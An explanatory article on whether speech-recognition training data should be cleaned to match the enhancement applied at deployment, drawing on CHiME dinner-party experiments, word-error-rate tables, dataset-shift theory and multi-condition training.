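# Should training data be cleaned to match the data a model will meet in deployment?

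## Cleaning training data and cleaning deployment data

Data cleaning is any processing that denoises, repairs or filters data before a machine-learning model uses it. Developers can clean the examples a model learns from (training-side cleaning) and the inputs it receives in use (deployment-side cleaning). The two choices interact because a model adapts to its training data, and cleaning changes what data looks like.

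Suppose a company builds a speech recogniser for a kitchen device. Its engineers collect household recordings, run them through speech enhancement (signal processing that reduces noise, echo or competing voices) and train the recogniser on the result. The device itself has no enhancement, perhaps because it has too few microphones or too little computing power. The recogniser therefore receives raw audio, with the sounds of an extractor fan, a hot pan and two people talking at once from opposite ends of the room. Its training data contained almost nothing like this. A recogniser trained on the original noisy recordings might well do better in this kitchen, even if it did worse on enhanced audio. In *An Investigation into the Effectiveness of Enhancement in ASR Training and Test*, Zorila, Boeddeker and colleagues (2019) tried several cleaning strengths on real dinner-party recordings. The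 recogniser trained on the most heavily cleaned audio made the most errors on raw audio.

### The four combinations

The training cleaner $T$ and the deployment cleaner $D$ are functions that each take a raw input and return a processed one, and $0$ stands for leaving the data alone. $E(T, D)$ is the error of a model trained on data cleaned with $T$ and run on inputs cleaned with $D$. If the training data and the deployment data are each either raw or cleaned, there are four cases. *CleanML* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2019) sets out the same four for errors in tables of data.

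| | Deployment inputs raw | Deployment inputs cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Training data raw | $E(0, 0)$ | $E(0, D)$ |
| Training data cleaned | $E(T, 0)$ | $E(T, D)$ |

The kitchen device is the lower left cell.

The definition can be made exact with the standard set-up for supervised learning, which *Optimal Data Distributions in Machine Learning*, a Caltech thesis, lays out for the case where training and test data differ. Let $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$ be the raw training examples, where $x$ is an input and $y$ the right answer. Let $\ell$ be a loss function, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Training searches the functions $h$ that the model can represent and picks the one with the lowest average loss on the cleaned examples:

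$$g_T = \arg\min_h \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(h(T(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

The error is then the expected loss of that function on deployment inputs, after the deployment cleaner has processed them:

$$E(T, D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y)}\big[\ell\big(g_T(D(x)),\, y\big)\big]$$

The question is which training cleaner gives the lowest error once the deployment cleaner is fixed:

$$T^*(D) = \arg\min_T E(T, D)$$

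Fixing $D$ is realistic because a product has a set number of microphones and its users will tolerate only so much delay, whereas developers can process a training set overnight as often as they like. Fixing $D$ also determines which comparisons count as evidence. Only a comparison down a column of the table, such as $E(0, D)$ against $E(T, D)$, isolates the effect of the training cleaner. A comparison along a row shows whether to clean the inputs of an existing model. If a study compares no cleaning with cleaning both the training and deployment data, any gain could come entirely from cleaning the deployment data.

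Cleaners also differ in strength, which is how much of the original noise or unwanted content they remove. With several strengths for both training and deployment data, the table becomes a larger grid. Its diagonal is matched cleaning, where both sides use the same kind of cleaner at the same strength. Strength orders cleaners only roughly, because two denoisers can remove equal amounts of noise but leave different artefacts, which are distortions added by the cleaning itself. A model trained on the output of one may therefore do badly on the output of the other.

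### Covariate shift and conditional shift

If $T$ and $D$ differ, the model trains on one distribution and runs on another. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) uses the term "dataset shift" for any such difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs. Two forms of dataset shift matter for cleaning, and they cause different kinds of damage.

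Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, but the relationship between inputs and answers, $p(y \mid x)$, does not. In the book's opening chapter, Amos Storkey gives the example of predicting lung cancer from a person's recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk for a person with any particular habits.

Covariate shift need not hurt a model that has learned the true relation between $x$ and $y$ everywhere, because that relation holds for whichever inputs turn up. It can hurt a model that is too simple to capture the relation everywhere. Storkey illustrates this with a straight line fitted to curved data. A line fitted to all the points describes any one region poorly, but a line fitted only to points near the test inputs predicts well for those inputs. A more flexible model could follow the whole curve,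 but this would mean computing many parameters that its predictions never use. By this reasoning, training on every sort of noise should hurt a small model more than a large one, and a small model should gain more from training data that resembles its deployment data.

Conditional shift, often called concept shift, is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, so the same input has a different distribution of outputs in training and deployment. For example, a model that learned from old data what 1,000 yen will buy will make errors after years of inflation, because 1,000 yen is now worth less. Storkey describes such cases using an underlying quantity $x_0$, here the inflation-adjusted value, which is not directly observed. The model receives $x = f(x_0)$, and the map $f$ changes between training and deployment.

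Cleaning can remove information that a model needs. Suppose a denoiser applied only to the training data tends to erase a faint final "s" along with the background hiss. Some training clips then sound like "cat" but have the transcript "cats", so the recogniser learns to treat that sound as ambiguous. In raw deployment audio the final "s" is intact, and a clip that sounds like "cat" nearly always means "cat". More training data from the same denoiser will not help, because it will have the same mismatch between sound and transcript.

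In practice it can be impossible to tell the two shifts apart. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then receives cartoons. People know that a drawn cat is still a cat, but the training data contains no drawings that would establish this. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that such gaps undermine the standard measure of conditional shift, which averages the difference between the training answer and the deployment answer at each input. Where the training distribution has no examples, the training answer is arbitrary, so the average can take any value, and no amount of data will determine it. The paper instead pairs training inputs with deployment inputs, mostly close neighbours, and compares the answers within each pair. It finds the pairs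 with optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. Heavy cleaning on one side only can easily create this problem, because a thoroughly denoised training set may contain no input that resembles one from a noisy kitchen.

### Transforming examples and dropping them

Denoising and repair change an example's input but keep the example and its answer in the training set. Filtering removes whole examples and leaves the rest unchanged. Developers call both "cleaning", and one pipeline can contain both. *The fifth 'CHiME' Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge* (Barker, Watanabe and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHiME-5, a public speech recognition challenge. The challenge's baseline recogniser comes with a denoising step that combines the signals of several microphones. Its training recipe also has a "data cleanup" stage that removes irregular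 utterances, 15% of the training total, and this stage consistently improved the recogniser trained afterwards.

Storkey treats dropping as a form of selection bias. Let $v = 1$ mean that an example survives the filter. The training distribution is then

$$p(x, y \mid v = 1) \propto P(v = 1 \mid x, y)\, p(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

If the chance that an example survives filtering depends only on the input $x$, the filter preserves $p(y \mid x)$ and causes at most covariate shift. If it also depends on the answer $y$, the filter distorts $p(y \mid x)$. Storkey gives the example of a collection of handwritten characters from which someone has discarded the illegible ones. People write some characters less clearly than others, so the filter removes a larger share of those characters.

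Denoisers and filters also differ at deployment, which directly affects the choice of $T$. A denoiser can run again on deployment inputs, moving a noisy kitchen recording towards the region that the training data covers. A filter can only drop an input, which means refusing to answer it. Some systems can do that, but a transcription service mostly cannot. If the system must answer, it faces a kind of input for which the filter removed all the training examples, and processing the input cannot restore the answers removed with them. On the other hand, a filter adds no artefacts to the data it keeps, which avoids one of the main dangers of denoising. A result about denoised audio is therefore weak evidence about filtered text, and it could mislead in either direction.

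### How speech researchers measure the effect

Speech is where researchers have argued about $T$ and $D$ longest, and their results need a little vocabulary.

In a traditional recogniser, the acoustic model is trained on audio to estimate which speech sound each short slice belongs to, typically taking one slice every 10 milliseconds. A pronunciation dictionary and a language model then turn those estimates into likely words. Newer "end-to-end" recognisers use a single network to map audio to text. Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition*, reviewed 32 systems from the two latest rounds of CHiME and found that most teams had switched to end-to-end designs. All the teams still relied on guided source separation, an enhancement method that uses information about who is speaking when to separate overlapping voices. Deployment data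 is therefore still cleaned even where end-to-end networks have replaced acoustic models, so how to treat the training data remains a practical question.

A microphone array is a set of microphones at fixed positions in one device. A speaker's voice reaches each one at a slightly different moment. A beamformer, the simplest kind of array enhancement, delays the signals so that the voice lines up across microphones and then adds them together. This strengthens the voice and partly cancels sound from other directions. Recognisers usually work from features that leave out these timing differences, as Zorila and colleagues point out, so array enhancement can use information that the recogniser never receives.

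The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the speech with the power of everything else in the recording. Engineers express it in decibels, as $10 \log_{10}(P_{\text{speech}} / P_{\text{noise}})$. At 0 decibels, speech and noise are equally powerful, and at 20 decibels the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. The ratio varies a good deal even among recordings of similar events. *The CHiME-8 DASR Challenge* (2024) compares two collections of recordings of four-person dinner parties. The average ratio is higher in the collection where people stay in a single room than in the one where they move between rooms and cook, with a lot of background noise.

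Word error rate is the usual measure of $E(T, D)$ in speech. A scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with a correct transcript and finds the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other:

$$\text{WER} = 100 \times \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{words in the correct transcript}}$$

If someone in the kitchen says "put the onions in the pan now" and the recogniser returns "put onions in the van right now", it has deleted "the", substituted "van" for "pan" and inserted "right". Three errors over seven spoken words give a word error rate of 42.9%. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *Speech and Language Processing*. All words also count equally, so losing "the" raises the rate as much as losing "onions".

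Speech papers often report improvements in relative terms, so a fall in error rate from 50% to 40% may be quoted as a 20% reduction rather than ten percentage points.

For the best systems of around 2023–4, Jurafsky and Martin list error rates of roughly 1.4% on clearly recorded audiobooks and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. Error rates on dinner parties were far higher in 2018. The strongest baseline that Barker and colleagues supplied had an error rate of 47.9% on audio from microphones that the guests wore, and 81.3% on beamformed audio from an array elsewhere in the room. The kitchen was the worst location, with a rate of 87.3% at one party, compared with 79.0% in the living room. Barker and colleagues suspected that this was because of background noise and because people move about more while they cook. Error rates this high leave a lot of room for cleaning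 to help, so a result from these recordings may not hold for easier audio.

### Three answers

There are three main positions on which $T$ to choose for a given $D$.

The matching position is that developers should clean training data as strongly as the deployment cleaner will clean its inputs, and no more strongly.

Advocates of variety argue that developers should leave training data uncleaned and as diverse as possible, even when a cleaner will run at deployment, because a model trained on many conditions better handles whatever inputs it receives.

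The deliberate-mismatch position is that the best training distribution $T$ need not resemble the deployment distribution $D$ at all. On this view, developers should look for the $T$ that gives the lowest error and expect that they will sometimes choose one that differs from $D$.

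## The case for matching the cleaning at both ends

The best prediction from a measurement depends on how noisy the measurement is. A model learns predictions suited to the noise in its training data, so it makes systematic errors if the noise in deployment is different. The case for matching rests on this fact, which even a model with one input and one parameter can demonstrate.

### A calculation with one noisy input

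Let the right answer be $y = x$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The model never receives $x$ itself. In training it receives $x$ plus random noise of variance $t$, and in deployment it receives $x$ plus random noise of variance $d$. Strong training-side cleaning gives a small $t$, and strong deployment-side cleaning gives a small $d$. The model multiplies its input by a slope $s$. Least-squares fitting sets the slope to the covariance of input and answer, divided by the variance of the input:

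$$s = \frac{1}{1 + t}$$

With no training noise the slope is 1, and the model returns its input unchanged. With $t = 1$, half the variance of the input is noise, and the model halves every input. In deployment, the expected squared error is

$$E = (1 - s)^2 + s^2 d$$

The first term is the error from shrinking the signal, and the second is the error from the noise that remains. The errors for three levels of noise are below.

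| | Deployment noise $d = 1$ | $d = 0.25$ | $d = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training noise $t = 1$ | **0.50** | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| $t = 0.25$ | 0.68 | **0.20** | 0.04 |
| $t = 0$ | 1.00 | 0.25 | **0** |

The lowest error in each column is on the diagonal, where the noise levels match. When $d = 1$, a model trained on clean data has an error of 1.0, which is no better than always answering zero, and matched training halves that error. When $d = 0.25$, the error is 0.20 with matched training, 0.25 with clean training and 0.3125 with training at $t = 1$, so in this column training on the noisiest data does more harm than training on clean data.

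Rearranging the error shows that this holds for every $d$:

$$E = \frac{d}{1 + d} + (1 + d)\left(s - \frac{1}{1 + d}\right)^2$$

Training affects only the second part, which is zero when $s = 1/(1+d)$, which happens when $t = d$. The first part is the error that remains after perfect matching. It shrinks as $d$ shrinks, so a developer who can choose both $t$ and $d$ should clean deployment inputs as well as possible and then match the training data to them.

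Conditional shift causes the damage here. If $x$ and the noise are normally distributed, an input of 2 has an average answer of 1 in training data with $t = 1$, but an average answer of 1.6 in deployment with $d = 0.25$.

The result assumes a linear model, unlimited training data, a single noise level in deployment, and cleaning that changes only the amount of noise. With few examples and $d$ below 1, slightly cleaner training data would do better, because the fitted slope would vary less from sample to sample. With several noise levels in deployment, a flexible model that could detect the level could apply a different slope to each, but only if it had trained on all of them. Real cleaners also remove some signal and add artefacts. The calculation therefore explains why matching might work, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

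### Training on speech as the cleaner leaves it

In 2000, engineers had two main ways to handle noisy speech. They could clean the incoming audio and pass it to a recogniser trained on clean speech, or they could train the recogniser on speech with the same noise as the deployment audio. Cleaning always leaves some residue, which was absent from the clean speech used in training. Training on noisy speech avoids that problem but does not recover the sounds that the noise hides.

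In *Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition Under Adverse Acoustic Environments*, Deng, Acero and colleagues (2000) added noise to clean recordings, ran a noise-reduction program on the result and trained the recogniser on the output, which they called "pseudo-clean" speech. They then ran the same program on the test audio. They used two such programs. Spectral subtraction estimates the noise spectrum and subtracts it from the recording, and SPLICE applies corrections learned from paired noisy and clean recordings of the same speech.

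The test material was 167 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, read by women, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. These are the word error rates at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, for steady white noise and for the babble of other voices:

| Training speech | Test speech | White noise | Babble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Noisy | 55.06% | 31.09% |
| Clean | Noisy, then spectral subtraction | 33.79% | 27.36% |
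| Noisy | Noisy | 14.03% | 8.57% |
| Noisy, then spectral subtraction | Noisy, then spectral subtraction | 11.74% | 10.49% |
| Noisy, then SPLICE | Noisy, then SPLICE | 11.15% | 8.38% |

The second and fourth rows use the same deployment cleaner and differ only in training data. In white noise, replacing clean training speech with pseudo-clean speech cut the error rate from 33.79% to 11.74%. The clean recordings were better audio, but the deployment program could not produce speech that clean.

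In white noise, a system that cleaned speech at both ends beat one that trained and ran on the same noise, which conventional wisdom at the time held to be impossible. In babble, the result depended on the cleaning program. Spectral subtraction at both ends gave more errors than no cleaning, because it assumes that noise is steady and babble is not. SPLICE did slightly better than no cleaning, but a gap of 0.19 points on 167 sentences means little. Matching removes the penalty for a difference between training and deployment, but it cannot restore speech that a poor cleaner has damaged.

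Matching also requires some knowledge of the deployment noise. Deng and colleagues trained one recogniser on ten types of noise at five levels each and tested it on two new types, using spectral subtraction throughout. In aircraft-cabin noise its error rate was 8.16%, close to the 7.57% of a recogniser trained for that noise. In restaurant noise its error rate was 17.02%, compared with 9.53% for a recogniser trained for restaurant noise.

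These experiments did not pair noisy training speech with cleaned test speech, so they cannot show whether a developer who will clean the deployment audio should also clean noisy training recordings. Nineteen years later, Zorila and colleagues ran that comparison on much harder material.

### The dinner-party experiment

By 2019 many speech researchers were making their training data noisier on purpose. In *Guided Source Separation Meets a Strong ASR Backend*, Kanda, Boeddeker and colleagues (2019) turned about 40 hours of dinner party recordings from CHiME-5 into roughly 4,500 hours of training audio by varying the speed and volume and adding echo and noise. They cleaned the test recordings but not the training recordings. Zorila and colleagues argued for cleaning the training data instead, even though the set shrinks when an array cleaner merges many microphone signals into one.

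The CHiME-5 recordings cover twenty parties in real homes, each with four friends and about two hours long. Sixteen parties are for training, two for development (tuning a system) and two for the final evaluation. Six four-microphone arrays placed around the home recorded each party, and the friends also wore in-ear microphones. Systems may use recordings from the worn microphones in training but not in the test. People talk over each other in about 22% of the training audio and 40% of the development audio, so competing voices are as much of a problem as noise.

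Zorila and colleagues processed the array recordings in four ways, from weakest to strongest:

- no processing
- BeamformIt, a beamformer that uses one array
- guided source separation with one array (four microphones)
- guided source separation with all six arrays (24 microphones)

Guided source separation first filters out late echoes. It then divides the recording into small cells, each covering a moment and a narrow band of frequencies. A voice from one place in the room produces a characteristic pattern of differences between the microphones' signals, so cells dominated by the same speaker have similar patterns. A statistical model with five components, one for each guest and one for noise, sorts the cells. It alternates between estimating the probability that each cell belongs to each component and using those probabilities to update each component's pattern.

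Without more information, this procedure can mix up the speakers, for example by assigning one person's low frequencies and another person's high frequencies to the same component. The "guide" lists the times at which each person starts and stops talking, which in CHiME-5 come from human transcribers. If two people are talking at some moment, each starts with a probability of one half. Anyone silent at that moment starts at zero, and the program resets their probability to zero after every round. Two people may talk over each other for a whole utterance, so the program also uses 15 seconds of audio on either side, where their turns are more likely to differ.

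The final probabilities set up a beamformer for the target voice. With one array, Zorila and colleagues also applied a mask, which turns down the cells that probably belong to someone else. They left the mask out with six arrays, where it distorted the speech more than it helped. The method needs no training data, as Cornell and colleagues point out, because it fits its model separately to each utterance. The same program can therefore process both training and test recordings.

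The experiment covers all sixteen combinations. The table gives the word error rate on the development parties, in per cent. GSS stands for guided source separation.

| Training audio (hours) | Test: none | Test: BeamformIt | Test: one-array GSS | Test: six-array GSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2,046) | 69.3 | 69.1 | 62.2 | 51.8 |
| BeamformIt (680) | 68.9 | 68.5 | 59.9 | 48.8 |
| One-array GSS (791) | 74.3 | 73.7 | 53.0 | 48.0 |
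| Six-array GSS (308) | 78.5 | 76.9 | 58.0 | 45.4 |

The error rate falls from left to right along every row, so stronger cleaning of the test audio helped every recogniser. In each of the last three columns, the error rate falls from top to bottom until the training cleaner matches the test cleaner, and any stronger training cleaner raises it. Both trends also hold on the evaluation parties. Zorila and colleagues concluded from this pattern that training data should be cleaned, provided that the cleaning in deployment will be at least as strong.

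Applying six-array cleaning to both the training and test audio cut the development error rate from 69.3% to 45.4%. Most of that improvement came from cleaning the test audio, which alone cut the rate to 51.8%. Cleaning the training audio as well lowered it by another 6.4 points. But applying the same cleaning to only the training audio raised the error rate from 69.3% to 78.5%.

A developer unsure whether the cleaner will always run in deployment can weigh these two figures against each other. If the choice is between six-array cleaning and none, cleaned training data is the better choice only when the cleaner runs on more than about 59% of the speech. On the evaluation parties, the benefit is 5.9 points when the cleaner runs and the loss is 13.2 when it doesn't, which raises the threshold to about 69%.

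The first column has a small exception. On raw test audio, the recogniser trained on BeamformIt output did slightly better than the one trained on raw audio, at 68.9% against 69.3%, and the order was the same on the evaluation parties. But BeamformIt changes these recordings very little. Running it on the test audio improved the raw-trained recogniser by only 0.2 points, so this is a very mild mismatch.

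In the third column, with one-array separation at test, training on six-array output gave 58.0%, which was worse than the matched 53.0% but better than the 62.2% from raw training audio. A developer who took the matching rule literally would reject the six-array training data and might use something worse. The table supports matching as the best choice, but it does not show that cleaning the training data more heavily than the test data is always worse than not cleaning it.

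Zorila and colleagues also broke the results down by how much the speakers overlapped, which gives some evidence about why matching works. In the segments with the least overlap, a recogniser trained on raw audio had an error rate of 48.3% on raw test audio and 48.8% after one-array separation. They attribute the slight increase to the mask, which distorts speech when there is no competing voice to remove. A recogniser trained on audio separated in the same way had an error rate of 42.2% on those segments. It had probably learned to recognise speech distorted by the mask, much as Deng's recogniser had learned the residue of noise reduction.

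### Training hours and the worn microphones

The sixteen combinations differ in training set size as well as cleaning. The raw training set is more than six times as large as the six-array set, and every set also contains the unprocessed recordings from the worn microphones.

The amount of training data cannot easily explain why six-array training won in the last column, because the six-array set was the smallest. It might explain why six-array training lost in the first two columns. To help check this, we can use a separate run in which Zorila and colleagues trained the same type of network on only 316 hours of raw audio. Its error rate on BeamformIt test audio was 68.7%, compared with 76.9% for the network trained on the 308-hour six-array set. Any difference in how the two runs decoded audio into words is unlikely to account for the 8.2-point gap. Training on the full 2,046 hours of raw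 audio gave about the same error rate as the 316 hours, at 69.1%. Much of the larger set is the same conversation recorded by additional microphones, so it contains far less new speech than its size suggests.

The worn microphones are a more serious complication. Žmolíková, Kocour and colleagues (2020), in *BUT System for CHiME-6 Challenge*, rebuilt the six-array mixture using recordings of the same parties. It came to 201 hours with the microphone from one ear and 308 hours with both, so the second microphone adds 107 hours. If the first adds as much, about 214 of the 308 hours, or 70%, are unprocessed audio from worn microphones. The same recordings make up only about a tenth of the 2,046-hour raw set.

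The "cleaned" training set was thus mostly uncleaned, although a microphone in the speaker's ear picks up the voice far better than one across the room. The larger share of this close-up speech could explain part of the difference between the top and bottom rows. The two middle rows are a better comparison because they are similar in size (680 and 791 hours) and worn microphones make up roughly 30% of each. Replacing BeamformIt with one-array separation in training cut the error rate from 59.9% to 53.0% when the test audio had one-array separation, but raised it from 68.9% to 74.3% when the test audio was raw. Neither size nor the worn recordings can plausibly explain both changes, so the results still support matching the cleaning in training and testing.

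These recordings limit how far the rule can go. Zorila and colleagues kept them because doing so reduced errors, and took this as evidence that variety makes a recogniser more robust. Their experiment shows that converting the distant recordings into the form they will have in deployment helps, but it gives no reason to throw out every recording that does not match.

### What later CHiME teams trained on

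The 2020 CHiME-6 challenge used recordings of the same parties, with better synchronisation between the arrays. The baseline in *CHiME-6 Challenge* (Watanabe, Mandel and colleagues, 2020) cleaned the test audio with guided source separation but, to keep the system simple, did not train on audio cleaned this way. Teams could therefore measure the effect of adding cleaned audio to the training set.

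*The STC System for the CHiME-6 Challenge* (Medennikov, 2020) lists the improvements one at a time. Training on separated audio came first, before any change to the test-side cleaning, and reduced the development error rate from 51.8% to 47.6%. This 4.2-point gain, from a different team, is smaller than the 6.4-point gain in the 2019 table. Six further refinements of the separation lowered the rate to 43.0%.

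Zorilă, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Toshiba's Speech Recognition System for the CHiME 2020 Challenge*, trained one network on partly cleaned array audio, with only the echo removed, and others of the same design on fully separated audio. When tested on separated audio from the development parties, the echo-removal network had an error rate of 45.81%, against 42.67% for a network trained on separated audio. The gap was smaller on the evaluation parties, at 46.09% against 44.78%. The network trained on separated audio also had an extra decoding pass, so the cleaning may not explain the whole gap.

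The same entry gives reason to doubt that stronger test-side cleaning always helps. The team separated its training audio with 12 microphones and tried both 12 and 24 on the test audio. Using 24 generally improved results slightly on the development parties, but on the evaluation parties it worsened results for every model tested with both. The echo-removal network also did worse, although it had never trained on 12-microphone output, so a mismatch is probably not the whole explanation. More microphones do not necessarily produce cleaner speech, and the order of strengths in the 2019 table may not hold for other recordings.

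Žmolíková and colleagues tested whether a matched training set should exclude everything else. They began with the 308 hours of worn and separated audio, which gave an error rate of 47.85%. Adding copies of the worn recordings with artificial echo lowered it to 47.57%, and then adding raw array recordings, for a total of 1,329 hours, lowered it to 47.31%. Because four times as much data lowered the error rate by only about half a point, the team used the small set for most of its experiments. The unmatched recordings did no harm, which suggests that including matched audio matters much more than excluding unmatched audio. The winning entry is consistent with this, since *The USTC-NELSLIP Systems for CHiME-6 Challenge* lists training on different versions of the official data among its main techniques.

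Cornell, Wiesner and colleagues (2023), in *The CHiME-7 DASR Challenge*, trained their baseline on recordings from all the microphones, artificially degraded copies of the close-up speech, and separated audio. They found the degraded copies and the separated audio critical to good performance. In their later review, Cornell and colleagues report that by CHiME-7 and CHiME-8 every team was putting separated audio into its training data.

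The review also suggests a benefit that has little to do with noise: matching lets a recogniser learn which voice to transcribe when its input is separated audio. Separation is imperfect and often leaves other people audible in the background, so the recogniser has to pick out the target speaker. A recogniser trained on separated audio can learn that this speaker is usually slightly louder and that the clip is centred on their speech. Raw recordings of overlapping guests provide these cues less reliably.

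The proportion of matched audio may matter as well. In the CHiME-7 baseline, matched audio made up 1.7% of 5,922 training hours. Karafiát, Veselý and colleagues (2023), in *BUT CHiME-7 system description*, built a 611-hour set in which it made up 29.1%. Error rates on the three development collections fell by between 1.3 and 2.6 points, with a tenth of the data. The new set also contained separated recordings from a second collection, which a bug had left out of the baseline, so the improvement did not come only from the higher proportion of matched audio.

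The team then added audiobook recordings mixed with echo and a second voice. This reduced the share of separated audio to 16.1%, yet error rates fell again, by 1.2 to 2.0 points. A final round of training on separated audio alone cut the error rate on the dinner parties from 30.2% to 25.4%, the largest gain on those recordings. In that round the team also trained a large pre-trained component that had been fixed until then, which probably contributed. But the final round still lowered the rate from 29.2% to 25.7% in another of the team's systems, which is listed as training that component from the start. The two approaches can therefore be combined by training on varied data first and finishing on data that matches deployment.

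Karafiát and colleagues also tried a stronger version of the separation program, which applied an additional mask to its output. Running it on the test audio raised the baseline recogniser's error rate on the dinner parties from 33.3% to 35.8%. The gap narrowed after the final round of training on separated audio, but the stronger version still had the higher error rate, at 26.6% against 25.4%.

These challenges provide much less evidence about the other half of the rule, the warning against training on audio that is cleaner than the deployment audio. Every system in CHiME-7 and CHiME-8 cleaned its test audio, so none had the mismatch behind the 78.5% result. The baselines did have a milder mismatch, because they guided the separation of training audio with speaking times from human annotations. In the main task, as in a real product, software has to estimate those times. Errors in the estimates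 make the separation worse, so the training audio is cleaner than the deployment audio even though the same program produced both.

Žmolíková and colleagues took part in both versions of the CHiME-6 task, and the error rate with the same acoustic model rose from 47.85% with human timings to 59.29% with estimated ones. Some of that increase comes from missed speech and words credited to the wrong person, which no change to the training audio would fix. Measuring how much is due to the mismatch would require separating the training audio with estimated timings too and comparing the results.

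The CHiME-7 organisers also ran Whisper, OpenAI's general-purpose recogniser, on the same separated audio as their baseline. With human timings, both had an average error rate of 28.8% on the development recordings. On the evaluation recordings, Whisper was slightly ahead, at 32.5% against 33.4%, although its training data may have included some of those recordings. The baseline had trained on audio from the separation program used in the test, but this gave it no advantage over Whisper, which had trained on far more data.

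## The case for training on varied, uncleaned data

Advocates of varied data doubt that developers know enough about deployment conditions to match them, because users move devices to other rooms, change microphones and speak differently from day to day. They prefer training data that covers every condition that might occur, and they object to cleaning because it makes recordings more alike. Speech researchers call this approach multi-condition training.

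Ko, Peddinti and colleagues argue in *A Study on Data Augmentation of Reverberant Speech for Robust Speech Recognition* that training data should cover most of the situations in which people will use a neural network. A network trained on representative data learns internal features that stay fairly stable when the speaker or the surroundings change, but it cannot extrapolate to inputs that differ too much from its training examples. Even Zorila and colleagues, who argue for cleaning, want the training data to vary at least as much as the test data.

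### Adjusting to the noise level

The calculation in favour of matching assumed a single slope and a single level of deployment noise. Suppose instead that half of the deployment inputs have no noise and half have noise of variance 1. If the training data has the same mixture, the average input variance is 1.5, and least-squares fitting gives a slope of 2/3, which is too low for the clean inputs and too high for the noisy ones.

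A flexible model can usually do better by estimating the noise level from the recording. During a pause the input is only noise, so its variance there gives an estimate $\hat{d}$. The model can then apply the slope $1/(1 + \hat{d})$ to the speech on either side of the pause. If the estimate is accurate, the expected squared errors are as follows.

| Training data | Slope | Error on clean inputs | Error on noisy inputs | Average |
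|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Noisy only | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Mixed | 2/3 for all inputs | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Mixed | Adjusted to the noise | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The adjusting model does as well on each kind of input as a model trained only on that kind. It needs varied data to learn the adjustment, because a training set with one noise level has no examples that require a different slope.

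### From speaking styles to simulated rooms

Early work on training with varied data dealt with speaking styles. Richard Lippmann, Edward Martin and Douglas Paul of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory described "multi-style training" in *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Nine men recorded 35 words, several of them easy to confuse, such as "go", "no" and "oh". For each man, the researchers trained one recogniser on five normal recordings of each word. They trained another on the same number of recordings, of which one was normal, one fast, one clear, one loud and one spoken with the pitch of a question.

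Multi-style training cut the average error rate on the five styles in the varied set from 18.4% to 4.6%. It also cut the average from 20.7% to 9.8% across normal speech and six conditions that neither training set contained, including soft speech, angry speech and speech during a demanding manual task. Recognition of normal speech improved too, which surprised Lippmann and colleagues. They traced this to day-to-day changes in the men's voices. The two recognisers did about equally well on recordings from the first session, but the multi-style one did better on sessions held in later weeks.

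These recognisers were too simple to adjust to each speaking style. They stored a mean and a variance for each acoustic measurement and gave less weight to measurements with a high variance. Varied training data raised the variance of the measurements that change with speaking style, so the recognisers relied on them less. A model can therefore benefit from varied data by learning which inputs to rely on less, as well as by learning to adjust.

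Aurora 2, a test from 2000 that many speech researchers adopted, applied the same comparison to background noise. It consists of spoken strings of digits with ten types of added noise, and it specifies two training sets, one clean and one that mixes clean and noisy speech. Meyer (2013), in *What's the difference?*, compared the standard recogniser with human listeners on five of the noises. These are the percentages of words that the recogniser got right at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels:

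| Test noise | In the multi-condition training set? | Clean training | Multi-condition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babble | Yes | 37.4 | 89.2 |
| Car | Yes | 44.4 | 94.0 |
| Airport | No | 41.1 | 90.9 |
| Station | No | 42.9 | 90.6 |
| Subway, over a simulated phone line | The noise, but not the phone line | 52.9 | 88.4 |

After multi-condition training, the recogniser was about as accurate in airport and station noise as in the noises from its training set. It did worst over the phone line, the condition in which the recogniser trained on clean speech did best, so variety in background noise did not fully prepare the recogniser for a different kind of distortion. Overall, Meyer found that the recogniser needed a signal-to-noise ratio of 11 decibels to get half the words right after clean training, but only 0.2 decibels after multi-condition training. Human listeners needed about −10 decibels.

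Recording speech in many real places is expensive, so researchers began to simulate the places. Peddinti, Chen and colleagues (2015) trained a recogniser on 5,500 hours of speech with simulated echo. Ko and colleagues then examined how realistic the simulation has to be. They built each distant recording $x_r$ from a close-up recording $x$:

$$x_r[t] = x[t] * h_s[t] + \sum_i n_i[t] * h_i[t] + d[t]$$

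Here $h_s$ is a room impulse response, which describes how a sharp click at the speaker's position would sound at the microphone. Convolution, written $*$, adds the room's echoes to the speech. Each $n_i$ is a noise from one spot in the room, such as a door, with echoes of its own, and $d$ is noise that arrives from all directions. The team had 325 impulse responses from real rooms and computed thousands more for imaginary rooms of random size and wall material.

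They trained on telephone conversations, then tested on telephone speech and on speech recorded from a distance. The word error rates were:

| Training data | Distant speech | Telephone speech |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 56.3% | 15.4% |
| Simulated echo only | 39.3% | 16.4% |
| Original and simulated echo | 40.4% | 14.9% |
| Original and real-room echo | 38.6% | 14.9% |
| Original and simulated echo, with noises | 34.9% | 15.0% |
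| Original and real-room echo, with noises | 34.7% | 15.1% |

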